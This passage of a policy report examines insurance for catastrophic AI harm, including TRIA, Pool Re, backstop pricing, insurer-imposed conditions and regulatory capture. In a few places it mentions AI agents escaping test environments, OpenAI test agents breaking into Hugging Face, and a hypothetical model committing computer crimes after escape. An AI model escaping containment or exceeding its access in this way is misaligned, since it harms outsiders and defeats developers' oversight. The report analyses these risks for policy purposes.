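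The rule is much weaker after a very large attack. Treasury has to recover its money only to the extent that insurers' own payments fall short of an industry threshold, which it recalculates every year and which has exceeded $40bn since 2020. Suppose the threshold is $45bn and an attack causes $100bn of insured losses, with deductibles totalling $30bn. Insurers pay $44bn in all and Treasury pays $56bn. Treasury must collect only 140 percent of the $1bn shortfall, or $1.4bn, though it may choose to collect more.

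Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), the government recovers small federal payments with a markup, while taxpayers may bear most of a very large one. For AI, a legislature should probably require recovery for the largest losses, since only those would reach the government's layer.

No attack has triggered TRIA, so its payment and recovery rules are untested. The program costs only $4m to $7m a year to run. Congressional Record (2026) includes an estimate that a seven-year extension would reduce the federal deficit by more than $1bn, presumably because the surcharges would bring in more than Treasury expected to pay out.

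### The renewal and Treasury's questions about cyber losses

TRIA expires on December 31, 2027. The House voted 373–15 on June 29, 2026 to extend it through 2034 (ABA Banking Journal, 2026, *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*). The Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both bills would extend the program by seven years, but they differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Neither bill was known to have become law by early December 2026.

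The House bill would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5m to $10m for attacks from 2029 onward. It would also set deadlines for the Treasury secretary to decide on certification. The U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in April, would change only the expiry date and the recoupment timetable.

Congress has let the federal terrorism insurance program lapse once, for about two weeks around the start of 2015. BOMA International (2026), which represents owners and managers of commercial buildings, says borrowers faced technical defaults on their loans and slower financing. It also warns that policies sold in 2027 could carry notices that terrorism cover will end that December. BOMA was lobbying for renewal, but its point about the notices is sound. If a developer's right to operate depended on its insurance, a lapse in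 government reinsurance could suspend that right.

TRIA would rarely help after an AI accident. It covers only attacks that are violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States (with a few exceptions), and aim to coerce the population or influence the government. Harm from a faulty medical model would not qualify, and neither would many criminal cyberattacks. In a 2025 report that Hermann summarizes, the Government Accountability Office found that even cyberterrorism might not readily qualify. It suggested that any federal response might need a separate program with clearer triggers. Since 2005, TRIA has also excluded professional liability insurance, which developers might use to cover harm from bad advice.

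In 2026 Treasury asked for comments on how the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) affects cyber losses, what changes would encourage businesses to buy cyber insurance, and whether reinsurers and investors would support it. The answers were to inform a report due to Congress by June 30. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) replied that Congress should create a separate cyber reinsurer. Under its proposal, the government would start paying once industry-wide losses passed a set amount, regardless of who caused them or why. Insurers would keep a first layer of losses and a share of the rest, Treasury's total liability would be capped, and a surcharge on policies would later repay the government. Participating insurers would have to share anonymized claims data.

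FDD's program would cover only risks that insurers already accept, so that the government would not be insuring events nobody can model. That condition suits cyber insurance, which is an active market. Private insurers sell so little cover to developers of large models that the same condition would leave the government covering very little. An AI backstop would have to be based on the compulsory policy and the pool instead.

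### Pool Re and payment in advance

Pool Re is a mutual owned by insurers of British commercial property. Members must offer terrorism cover to commercial customers who ask for it, and they pay Pool Re to reinsure that cover. After an attack, each member pays claims up to its retention, and Pool Re pays the rest from a fund of more than £6bn built up from premiums and investments. It also buys reinsurance from private companies. If the fund and this reinsurance run out, the Treasury lends Pool Re the remainder, with no fixed limit, and Pool Re repays the loan from later premiums. In return for the guarantee, Pool Re pays the Treasury a share of its premiums.

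Pool Re has paid claims for more than a dozen attacks without ever needing government money. For three decades it charged according to location, so cover cost more in central London than in the countryside. A customer who wanted terrorism cover had to insure all its properties, which stopped companies from insuring only the ones most likely to be attacked. Since 2025 member insurers have reinsured their terrorism business as a whole, which gives them more freedom to set prices. CSIS notes that Pool Re extended its cover in 2018 to physical damage from cyber terrorism.

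Pool Re covers buildings and lost business, so its record doesn't show how quickly it could settle injury claims. The record is better evidence that an industry can pay for a backstop in advance for thirty years without losing its insurers, at least when claims are modest. AI developers would have to build a fund from a much smaller base, since Pool Re collects from insurers with customers all over Britain.

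### Who finally pays $79.5bn

Suppose the government covers all $79.5bn above the pool, and the accident happens after five years. If the government charges nothing for this guarantee, taxpayers bear the whole $79.5bn, or about $600 per US household. Victims receive everything the court awarded, provided the pool's members also pay in full.

The government could pay victims immediately and recover the money afterwards by taxing the industry. Repaying $79.5bn over 20 years at 4 percent interest would take about $5.85bn a year. If AI companies earned $200bn a year, that would be a levy of roughly 3 percent, and they would pass part of it on to customers. Companies that did not exist when the accident happened would also pay.

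If the government charges in advance, the fair price depends on the chance of the accident. In the example that chance is 1 percent a year, so the expected payment above the pool is $795m a year for each developer. Five developers with the same risk would pay about $4bn a year, and after five years the fund would hold $19.9bn, ignoring interest. If the accident happened then, the government would have to lend the other $59.6bn. Repaying that loan at 4 percent interest would take all five developers' fees for about 23 years, leaving nothing to save for the next accident.

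The last column of the table shows how much of its $200m cost the precaution would recover. Developer D, whose model caused the accident, has $10bn in assets, a $500m private policy with a risk-based premium, and a $4bn share of any payment by the pool.

| Arrangement | Who finally pays the $79.5bn | What the precaution saves D each year |
|---|---|---|
| No backstop | D pays $6bn and victims bear $73.5bn | $52.5m |
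| Free guarantee | Taxpayers | $22.5m |
| Recovery afterwards through equal levies | The five developers and their customers, over 20 years | $102m, if D survives |
| Fee in advance, the same for everyone | The five developers and their customers, partly before the accident | $22.5m |
| Fee in advance, based on risk | The same | $420m |

If a free government guarantee pays out before D's own assets are used, the precaution saves D $20m on its expected payment to the pool and $2.5m on its private premium. Without the guarantee, the precaution would also save D $30m in expected losses, because D's remaining $6bn would be at risk. The guarantee therefore more than halves D's financial incentive to take the precaution. The government can avoid this by taking D's remaining money first, although that would bankrupt the company.

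Because the government recovers its payout through a levy afterwards, the developers have a reason to watch one another. Each of D's four rivals would save almost $100m a year, counting both the levy and the pool, if D took the precaution. D needs another $98m to make the precaution worthwhile, so two of them could easily share the cost. Without the levy, their limited shares in the pool did not give them enough reason to do that. But the incentive depends on the rivals believing that the government will collect. After a crash in AI companies' share prices, a legislature might cancel the levy to protect the surviving companies, which would turn the arrangement into a free guarantee.

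Only the risk-based fee saves D more than the precaution costs. It also makes D contribute before the accident, when it still has money. To set this fee, the government would have to judge how risky each developer is, which private insurers already struggle to do. It could avoid some of this work by charging each developer a fixed multiple of its private premium, but any mistake in that premium would carry over to the much larger government layer.

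### Proposals for AI

Trout and Stetler both proposed federal programs for AI catastrophes before 2026. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a wider scheme, with a pricing model and government oversight, that could also cover self-driving vehicles and hospital risk-management tools. The more of these ordinary uses a backstop covered, the more it would compete with private insurers that can already insure them.

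CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop but introduce it in stages. The backstop would cover losses above the limits of private policies and an industry-funded pool. CSIS first wants a database of AI incidents, so that officials can estimate the losses, and a national map of the AI risks that insurers now exclude. It cites Abraham and Sharkey's view that fears about the insurability of AI are exaggerated, and replies that if Abraham and Sharkey are right, the backstop "would never trigger and thus would cost nothing."

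This reply leaves out the value of the promise. In the example, a fair price for the government's promise is $795m a year for each developer. A developer that gets the promise for free receives a benefit of that size in every year without an accident, and its investors may accept more risk as a result. A rarely used backstop would cost the public little only if accidents were also very unlikely.

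*Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the insurance industry's case. Its authors include people from the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CSIS, most of them favor government involvement, and several of their employers would gain from it. The paper's criticism of TRIA's terms is more credible because those terms would be generous to insurers.

For now, Carpenter and colleagues would copy only one part of TRIA, the annual exercise in which Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate what they and the government would pay. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240bn. More than 700 insurers took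 part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a similar exercise at Lloyd's in 2023.

An AI version of the Treasury exercises would be cheap and could begin before Congress agrees on a backstop. It would show how losses from a fault in one model would be divided among private policies, the pool and the government. Insurers in these exercises estimate the cost of an event that Treasury describes, but do not have to estimate how likely it is. The results would therefore help a legislature choose the size of each layer, but would be much less useful for deciding what to charge.

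China is using public policy to expand AI insurance. On March 2, 2026, four government bodies, including the science ministry and the financial regulator, issued 20 guidelines on insurance for technology companies. CSIS reports that they call for specialized products and a national system of risk reserves for priority industries, including AI. The first pilot zones are around Beijing and Shanghai and in the region that includes Hong Kong. PICC, a state-controlled insurer, already sells cover for claims that AI-generated content has infringed copyright or misused someone's likeness.

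A reserve collects money in advance, so the Chinese plan resembles Pool Re more than TRIA. The plan's stated aim is to speed up the adoption of new technology. CSIS reports that premiums for technology insurance grew about 44 percent in 2025, against 7.4 percent for insurance as a whole, though it advises caution about Chinese insurance statistics. These figures suggest that public support can increase sales, but they do not show whether insured companies became more careful. CSIS does not want the United States to import the Chinese system, which relies on state-controlled insurers and faces fewer lawsuits.

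### The case against

TRIA's critics call it a subsidy because insurers pay nothing in advance for reinsurance that covers 80 percent of their terrorism losses above a deductible. If an insurer had $1bn of terrorism risk above its deductible, Treasury would pay up to $800m. If private reinsurers charged 3 percent for that cover, TRIA would save the insurer $24m a year, and competition would push insurers to pass some of the saving on to building owners. Owners of the most likely targets would save the most, so they would have less reason to build elsewhere or spend on protection.

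According to CSIS, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence that TRIA has caused moral hazard of this kind. The surcharge recovers some of the money, but commercial policyholders pay it whether or not they took precautions. However, Carpenter and colleagues cite Treasury and the Congressional Research Service for the view that TRIA has made private terrorism insurance more robust. Both could be true, since a subsidy can revive a market and also weaken the incentive to take care.

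A free government guarantee is more dangerous for AI than for terrorism because it lowers the developer's cost of creating the risk. A developer decides whether to train a dangerous model, how to test it and who may use it, whereas the owner of an office tower can make it harder to attack but does not decide whether terrorists exist.

A legislature that acts now would also have to set a price without knowing the probability of a loss. If each developer has a 1 percent yearly chance of a $100bn accident, the government's expected payment for losses above the pool is $795m a year per developer. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, where a loss that large is far rarer, the expected payment for the same layer is about $1.6m. The first estimate is about 500 times the second, and existing claims data are not enough to tell which is closer.

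Starting without data can also make later changes difficult. In 2026 a proposed amendment to the House bill would have cut TRIA's federal share from 80 to 70 percent, raised the trigger to $250m and ordered a study of annual fees for insurers. The committee rejected it 49 to 2. Companies that receive a free guarantee have reason to lobby to keep it free, and 24 years after TRIA began, insurers still pay nothing in advance for its cover.

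Waiting is also risky, because if an accident happened before the rules were in place, the government would probably pay victims on terms devised during the crisis. A sensible compromise would be to pass the rules now, begin with a small federal layer and a substantial fee, and let the layer grow as incident reports accumulate. If the fee proved too high, the government could return the excess, which would be easier than introducing a charge later.

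### Defining and certifying an event

Unclear policy wording can lead to expensive disputes, as it did between the drug company Merck and its insurers. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and disabled thousands of Merck's computers. Merck claimed about $1.4bn under its property insurance. Several governments blamed the Russian military, and its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike acts.

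A New Jersey court sided with Merck, and an appeal court affirmed the decision in 2023, reasoning that the exclusion concerned military action and did not apply to an attack on a business's software. The parties settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack and a day before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

Merck could survive the wait, but people injured by an AI system might not be able to pay their medical bills for that long. A government backstop also adds another definition of war to dispute. If a foreign government used a model to shut down a power grid, the private policy, the pool and the federal program might each define war differently, and an insurer that had to pay the victims might then be unable to claim from the government. The statute should therefore apply one definition at every layer. FDD suggests a narrow war exclusion, limited to major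 combat between states within a clear geographic boundary, which would leave most state-backed hacking insured.

CSIS wants the law to state beforehand what kind of model failure counts, how large the combined losses must be and which official decides. TRIA gives the decision to the Treasury secretary. The House bill would require the secretary to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and decide within 90 days of the announcement. If information was lacking, the secretary could extend the review until as late as a year after the damage. If the secretary missed the deadline, the attack could not qualify.

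These deadlines would work badly for AI. They begin only when the secretary starts a review, and the bill does not force the secretary to start one. A secretary who feared that certifying an AI catastrophe would frighten investors could wait. Even if the secretary started promptly, a year might be too short to discover that deaths at many hospitals had the same cause. Insurers and claimants should be able to demand a review, and the deadlines should run from their request.

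FDD's trigger, based on total losses across the industry, would remove the need to determine motive, but someone would still have to decide which losses belong to the event and estimate their size. This is difficult for liability claims because the total is uncertain until courts rule or the parties settle. The official could provisionally certify an event from the claims already filed, release money for urgent needs, and adjust the government's share as judgments arrived. The first payments could be loans to the pool, to limit the cost of mistakes.

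Harm that builds up slowly would still be hard to fit to any trigger. A companionship chatbot might contribute to a few deaths a month for several years without any single month looking like a catastrophe. If the law counted losses by calendar year, as TRIA does, the total for any one year might never reach the government's layer. Counting every loss from one version of a model together would solve this but could leave the government exposed to claims for decades.

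### What the statute must state

A legislature that decided to add a government layer would have to settle at least the following terms. The figures are illustrative.

1. The government reimburses only liability that the compulsory policy covers, under the same definitions and exclusions. Developers' own losses, such as damaged computers, stay outside.
2. An event means all losses from the same dangerous behavior in the same version of a model, provided that claimants file within ten years of the first injury.
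3. A named official decides whether an event qualifies within 90 days of a request, and a court can review a refusal but cannot delay provisional payments.
4. The government's layer begins at $20.5bn for each event. If a member of the pool cannot pay, the government either covers the missing money or leaves victims short. In the earlier example, where one member could find only half of its $4bn share, covering it would raise the government's bill from $79.5bn to $81.5bn.
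5. The industry keeps part of the loss above that point. At TRIA's 20 percent, the five developers would owe another $15.9bn, or $3.2bn each, which the weaker ones could not pay. A 5 percent share would cost them about $800m each.
6. The government's payment has a limit, or it has none. If there is a limit, the law must say whether victims share the available money in proportion to their losses or whether injured people come before owners of damaged property.
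7. Developers pay a yearly fee that rises with their assessed risk, and the money goes into a separate fund that the government cannot spend on anything else.
8. If the fund is too small, a levy on AI revenue repays the difference with interest over a fixed period. New companies either join the levy from their first year or receive a temporary exemption, and cancelling it requires a new law.
9. The program ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it, but it continues to cover harm from models that developers released before then. Otherwise a developer could lose its backstop while millions of people were still using its model.

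## Using insurance conditions to make developers safer

Pools, bonds and a government reinsurer determine who pays after an accident, but insurers can also make accidents less likely by attaching conditions to the cover. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives the early example of a fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 in Philadelphia, a fast-growing city whose crowded wooden houses often burned down. The mutual encouraged brick building and better firefighting. All three writers have ties to AIUC, an AI insurance start-up, and their piece leaves out cases in which insurers made no difference.

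A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbors' houses from fire but gets nothing for doing so. An insurer that covers the whole street does benefit, because it pays fewer claims. An insurer covering several AI developers would likewise benefit from safer models. Whether it would push the developers to make them safer depends on how much it stands to lose and how much it can see inside the companies.

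### Six tools and what each one needs

An insurer can turn away the worst applicants. It can charge developers less if they take a precaution, or refuse to insure them without it. It can send inspectors while the policy is in force, and if a developer breaks the conditions, it can refuse to renew the policy or, under some contracts, refuse to pay claims. It can also study past accidents and pay for research into preventing new ones.

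| Tool | What the insurer must be able to see inside the developer |
|---|---|
| Screening | Failed safety tests as well as passed ones, near misses, and who can overrule the safety staff |
| Premium discount | How much a precaution reduces expected claims, and whether it stays in place all year |
| Required safeguard | Whether the safeguard works everywhere, including on models still in testing |
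| Inspection | Activity logs, the security around the model's parameters, and staff who can speak freely |
| Refusal of cover | What managers knew about a fault, and when they knew it |
| Research into losses | The causes and costs of accidents at several developers, with permission to combine them |

OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so an insurer that checked only products on sale would have missed the danger. Developers will resist giving outsiders access to systems still in testing, but an inspector can learn a lot from logs, test results and interviews without a copy of the model.

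Premium discounts give developers little reason to take precautions when the policy is small compared with the possible harm. If developer D took its $200m precaution, which halves its 1 percent yearly chance of a $100bn accident, a premium equal to the expected claims on a $2bn policy would fall from $20m to $10m, which is too small a saving to persuade D to spend $200m.

Requiring the precaution would influence D more strongly. If D's system earns $1bn a year and the law forbids D to run it without insurance, D would rather spend the $200m than shut down. But the precaution saves the insurer only $10m a year in expected claims, and a rival insurer could win D's business by not requiring it. Insurers will therefore tend to require only precautions that are cheap compared with the limits on their cover. A legislature that wants the expensive precautions has to raise those limits or require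 the precautions by law.

Refusing to pay claims is a bad way to enforce the conditions of compulsory cover because it hurts the victims. British motor insurers must usually pay an injured person even if the driver broke the terms of the policy, and can then try to recover the money from the driver. The same rule would suit AI developers. A solvent developer would still bear the cost of breaking a condition.

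### The dispute over regulation by insurance

In a 2012 article, *Outsourcing Regulation*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers do much of a regulator's work. Insurers estimate harm, judge which precautions are worthwhile, monitor their customers and investigate accidents. Trout summarizes why insurers would reduce the risk that creates demand for their product. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it saves money on every accident it prevents. Lower risk also allows lower prices, which attract customers, and large companies often buy a policy partly for the safety advice that comes with it.

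Customers who accept monitoring also tend to be more careful. Trout cites a US study of motor insurance in which safer drivers were more likely to agree to monitoring, and those who agreed then became 30 percent safer.

As Trout reports it, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that an insurer often cannot keep the benefit of making customers safer. If it pays for safety research, a competitor that did not pay for it can offer the now safer customers a lower premium. The customers may also decide they no longer need insurance. Advice can annoy customers, and an insurer that gives bad advice may be sued.

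Liability insurers also have an incentive to make harm harder to prove, not just to prevent it, because they pay only if the victim can prove a claim. Trout cites a 2015 study by Shauhin Talesh, which found that insurers covering employers against discrimination claims focused on coaching them to avoid lawsuits rather than on making workplaces fairer. Another study he cites found strong evidence of moral hazard after drivers took out motor insurance.

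In his 2024 paper on nuclear power, Trout claims that none of the obstacles Abraham and Schwarcz describe would apply to catastrophic AI risk. He argues that customers could not drop compulsory cover, and that insurers would not compete because they would have to pool their money to offer it. His claim is too confident, since pooling would not remove the temptation to make harm harder to prove. But the two sides are closer than the titles suggest, because Abraham and Schwarcz accept that mutuals and specialist insurers can reduce losses. Their criticism therefore applies mainly to general insurers competing for ordinary customers.

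### What nuclear insurers did

American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the primary layer of liability insurance for US reactors, employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the plants. Their findings go into an "Engineering Rating Factor", which can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. Trout reports that this factor correlates with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with the safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's inspection body, which suggests that the insurers can tell better plants from worse ones.

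The surcharge probably has little effect. Even a 50 percent surcharge on a one-reactor site's average premium would add only about $550,000 a year, a small fraction of the cost of running a reactor. The inspections probably matter more, because the insurer gives the plant its report and recommendations.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the nuclear operators' mutual insurer, requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also circulates good practice. Members have a strong reason to heed the Institute's warnings. When one utility ignored them, the Institute went to the utility's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

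In a 2026 post, Trout says serious safety incidents at US nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90%, "in no small part thanks to insurers." It is impossible to measure how much insurers contributed, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators knew that another meltdown could end the industry. Trout also lists peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of government action among the reasons self-regulation worked. The nuclear record is good evidence that insurers can add to the work of a strict regulator. It is weaker evidence of what insurers could achieve alone with AI developers, who have no regulator with comparable powers.

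Reactors also change slowly, while a developer can replace its model several times a year. The findings of an annual inspection would often apply to a model no longer in use, so the insurer would have to inspect again after each major change.

### What cyber insurers did

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) present the main evidence against relying on insurers in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*. They trace cyber insurance from 2002, when California passed the first US law requiring companies to disclose data breaches, and ask whether the conditions that held insurers back also exist in AI.

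In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Many of them expected insurers to use claims data to find out which security measures worked and reward customers who adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff find that this mostly did not happen. Companies left many attacks unreported, and data went out of date as attackers changed their methods. Insurers relied on long questionnaires instead of technical checks, so a customer that encrypted its data badly could still truthfully answer that it used encryption.

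Most cyber insurers ended up setting premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same for AI, because assessing an AI system takes even more expertise and an insurer trying to grow quickly has reason to skip that expense.

Lawyers have sometimes made it harder for companies to learn from data breaches. A 2015 study cited by Schwarcz and Wolff put the average legal cost of a breach at $1.07m, compared with $990,000 for detecting and investigating it. Trout accepts that insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the breached company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. If insurers did this after a chatbot contributed to a death, the developer's own safety staff might never learn what went wrong.

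Trout proposes requiring disclosure and making liability strict, so that a company gains less by hiding evidence of carelessness. California's SB 53 requires disclosure but, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out in a separate post, it does not focus on developers' liability, as the bill the governor vetoed in 2024 did.

Insurers now commonly require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, and software that detects intrusions on individual computers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard in the 2010s. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that a company may turn it on but overlook some old accounts. Both claims are plausible, since a requirement can spread a simple safeguard widely even if nobody checks every installation.

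The two sides also interpret the insurers' losses differently. In 2017, despite the NotPetya attack, US cyber insurers spent only about 32 percent of their premiums on claims. Trout takes such figures as a sign that insurers price the total risk well. He blames the pandemic for the jump in claims in 2020 and 2021, but Schwarcz and Wolff say the surge in ransomware (attacks that lock data until the victim pays) began before it, in 2019. Even if insurers price the risk well, they can make steady profits without their customers becoming any safer.

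Schwarcz and Wolff's article does not compare breaches at insured and uninsured companies, so it cannot establish that insurance had no effect. But it makes a strong case that competing insurers with low coverage limits will price risk crudely. They also argue that insurers will find it hard to build expertise because AI losses are spread over many kinds of policy. That applies less to compulsory cover for a few developers, which would concentrate those losses in one kind of policy.

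They conclude that governments should start requiring audits, tests and incident reports now. They note that Congress did not pass a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks until 2022, twenty years after California's disclosure law. That advice is compatible with compulsory insurance, and insurers would need the same reports.

### Why rare disasters that harm strangers may be the best case

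Trout's December 2025 article tries to explain why insurers make companies safer in some industries but not in others. He first asks what would make a company careless even though the law holds it liable, since the most insurance could do is correct those causes. He then asks whether the insurer has the means and the motive to correct them. The table applies the first question to his four kinds of accident, using his AI examples.

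| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows bad advice from a model. Customers can leave, so the developer already has reason to improve. | A model reproduces somebody's copyrighted work. Liability matters more, but regular claims teach the developer the cost. |
| Large and rare | A coding agent puts a fault into a major technology platform. Customers care, but few have seen such a failure. | A model escapes during testing and commits serious computer crimes. Outsiders cannot take their business elsewhere, and no past accident has taught the developer the cost. |

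Insurers have the most room to improve safety when developers underestimate their own risks. People tend either to ignore very unlikely disasters or to exaggerate them, and young companies with confident founders are especially likely to ignore them. Managers may hold a post for only a few years, so an accident expected once in a century seems like someone else's problem. Competition also favours optimists, because the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

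Suppose developer D believes that its yearly chance of a $100bn accident is 0.1 percent, when it is really 1 percent. D would expect a precaution that halves this chance to save it $5m a year, because it can lose at most its $10bn of assets. If an insurer that knows the true chance sells D a $2bn policy at the expected cost of claims, the precaution also cuts the premium by $10m a year. D would then spend up to $15m a year on the precaution instead of $5m, which is still far below the $500m a year that it is worth to society. Trout accordingly expects insurers to guarantee a minimum of safety, not the ideal amount.

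An insurer's motive to study risk depends on the size and number of its policies. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100m get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. Insurers can enter a new market with small policies, charge a rough price and learn from the claims, but the first claim on a $2bn policy could be ruinous, so the insurer has to study the danger beforehand.

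In the pollution studies that Trout cites, insurance against small, frequent pollution had a weak effect or made matters worse, while insurance against large events such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced them. Trout calls his review of the empirical research cursory and asks for more testing.

He recommends a mandate that covers only the few developers of the most advanced models, for named catastrophes, with limits of at least $2bn. It would forbid insurers to exclude harms such as failures of critical infrastructure, and would accept only insurers with strong financial ratings. He thinks a bad mandate would cover many companies and many kinds of harm with limits of about $100m, and would allow exclusions and captives. Insurers would then compete on price and wait for claims, and the largest developers would insure themselves.

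Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell cover with limits of a few hundred million dollars, at annual premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects no insurer to offer limits well above $500m. He would prefer developers to form a mutual, and the government would push them to do so by threatening to set up a joint underwriting association that would charge them more. Developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators do with their own industry bodies. The mutual or the association would probably be the only insurer in the market, so no rival could benefit from its research.

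A single insurer might resist higher safety standards. Where victims must prove negligence, courts often judge a company against the practice of its industry. An insurer covering the whole industry would want each developer to meet the existing standard, but it might avoid research that raised the standard, because every customer would then owe more. Trout relies on strict liability to prevent this.

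The framework is also weaker for two of the dangers people most fear from AI. Insurers struggle to prevent losses from crime, because criminals adapt to each new defense, and from injuries that appear years after their cause, because the company responsible may have closed or replaced its managers before its insurer can raise the premium. Slow damage to some users' mental health from a chatbot may be an injury of this second kind.

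Trout joined AIUC after finishing the research, which the company did not fund. His argument is mostly theoretical, and he does not estimate how much safer an insured developer would be.

### AIUC-1 as a live example

AIUC's own product is a partial test of these ideas. In 2025 it published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that businesses sell to other businesses. Outside testers must repeat their tests at least every three months, for example by trying to manipulate the agent, draw harmful content from it or make it invent answers. An insurer can require certification as a condition of cover or consider it when setting the price.

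Trout, Dattani and Kvist explain why a company would adopt an insurer's safeguards. When Microsoft promised in late 2023 to protect customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims, competitors made similar promises within months because buyers had come to expect them. Smaller sellers could not make a convincing promise from their own funds, so they bought insurance to win large contracts, and they had to adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it.

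Repeated tests can show whether a particular version of an agent resisted a particular set of attacks, and whether the agent did better than it had three months earlier. They can also catch a safeguard that an update has accidentally disabled, which a yearly questionnaire would miss.

The success rate of test attacks can fall without the agent becoming much harder to manipulate. If 80 of 1,000 attacks succeed in the first quarter and 20 in the second, the developer may only have blocked the attacks it saw. Testers can check this by keeping some attacks secret. If 20 in 1,000 familiar attacks succeed but 70 in 1,000 new ones do, most of the improvement comes from familiarity with the test.

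Test scores cannot show that certification prevents injuries. Showing that would require comparing claims at certified and uncertified companies, while allowing for the likelihood that careful companies are more likely to seek certification. If 200 certified companies each had a 2.5 percent chance of a claim in a year, and 200 similar uncertified companies each had a 5 percent chance, the expected result would be five claims against ten, and a gap that size often arises by chance. A reliable comparison would need about 900 companies in each group, or the same 400 companies followed for four or five years.

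Such a comparison will never be possible for the five or so developers of the largest models. AIUC-1 also works through customers' fear of buying a bad product, and under Trout's framework, insurance should add least there. AIUC-1's success with sellers of business software would be weak evidence that insurers could stop a developer's model from harming strangers.

### Directors' insurance and reported faults

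In 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force on AI, suggested another way insurance could influence technology companies. The companies had made a voluntary agreement on internal controls, with no obvious penalty for ignoring it. According to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, Sacks wrote on social media that if someone reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny directors-and-officers cover. This insurance protects executives from paying personally when, for example, shareholders sue them.

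Suppose a safety engineer reports that a developer's agents can escape their test environment, and the executives carry on anyway. After an accident, shareholders sue the executives, and the insurer refuses to pay, arguing that they knew of the danger. A $10m rise in premium hardly matters to a company with $10bn, but a large uninsured judgment could ruin the people who decide whether to delay a release.

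Executives who could lose their cover because of a written warning have a reason to discourage written reports, much as lawyers kept investigators' findings from companies after data breaches. The insurer would do better to penalize a failure to act, for instance by refusing cover only if managers left a reported fault unanswered for 30 days. It could also refuse cover to executives who punished the person who reported the fault.

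Directors' insurers have little record of this kind of supervision. Trout cites a 2006 study by Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, which found that these insurers often fail to take steps that could limit corporate misconduct. Sacks's idea would also have to work alongside the compulsory policy, because directors' cover is not designed to compensate injured members of the public. If an insurer refused a shareholder claim, that compensation would not be affected.

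### How an observer could tell whether conditions work

A regulator could judge the scheme from documents that insurers already produce, if the law required insurers to hand over their quotations, refusals, inspection findings and each year's conditions in confidence. It should first look for price differences between developers of similar size and use. If one pays 8 percent for a $2bn limit and another pays 6 percent, the gap is $40m a year, and the insurer should be able to name the safeguards that explain it. If the first developer adopts those safeguards and its premium doesn't fall, the price probably reflects revenue, as Schwarcz and Wolff predict. If every developer's premium rises at once, the cause is more likely to be the supply of capital than any developer's conduct.

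The most encouraging kind of refusal would be one where an insurer turns down a developer for a stated fault, then accepts it after an inspector confirms the repair. CSIS calls refusing every developer "regulating by withdrawal". If insurers never refuse anyone, their screening is probably a formality. A mutual would need written reasons for its refusals anyway, because it could not shut out a developer arbitrarily. The McCarran-Ferguson Act, a US law, exempts insurers from much of federal competition law, but not from the ban on boycotts.

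At renewal, the regulator could compare the new conditions with the old ones and count how many of the new ones require the developer to do something it was not already doing. Conditions that every developer already met would change nothing, however many there were. If an insurer responded to an accident at one developer by requiring another to start monitoring agents during testing, that would be evidence that insurers learn from losses and pass on what they learn.

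The regulator could also check the insurer's ratings against its own, as researchers did with the Engineering Rating Factor in the nuclear industry. A fall in reported incidents would be the easiest sign of improvement to find but the least reliable, because developers might simply be reporting less. The fall would be more convincing if testers using attacks the developer had not seen also found fewer faults over the same period.

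## Keeping the scheme from serving the firms it regulates

A regulator can check premiums, refusals and inspection findings, but this does little good if developers control the regulator. In regulatory capture, an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it, or the officials who enforce them, to its own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the usual result of regulation. One of his examples was the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, which tended to be stricter where trucks competed most with railroads.

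An industry can capture its regulator without bribing anyone, because a few companies gain a lot from a favorable rule while each member of the public loses little. In the earlier example, a fair price for the government's guarantee above the pool was $795m a year for each developer. If five developers received it free, together they would gain about $4bn a year. Few US households would spend an afternoon opposing a rule that cost them about $30 a year each, but a developer could sensibly spend $50m a year lobbying to keep it.

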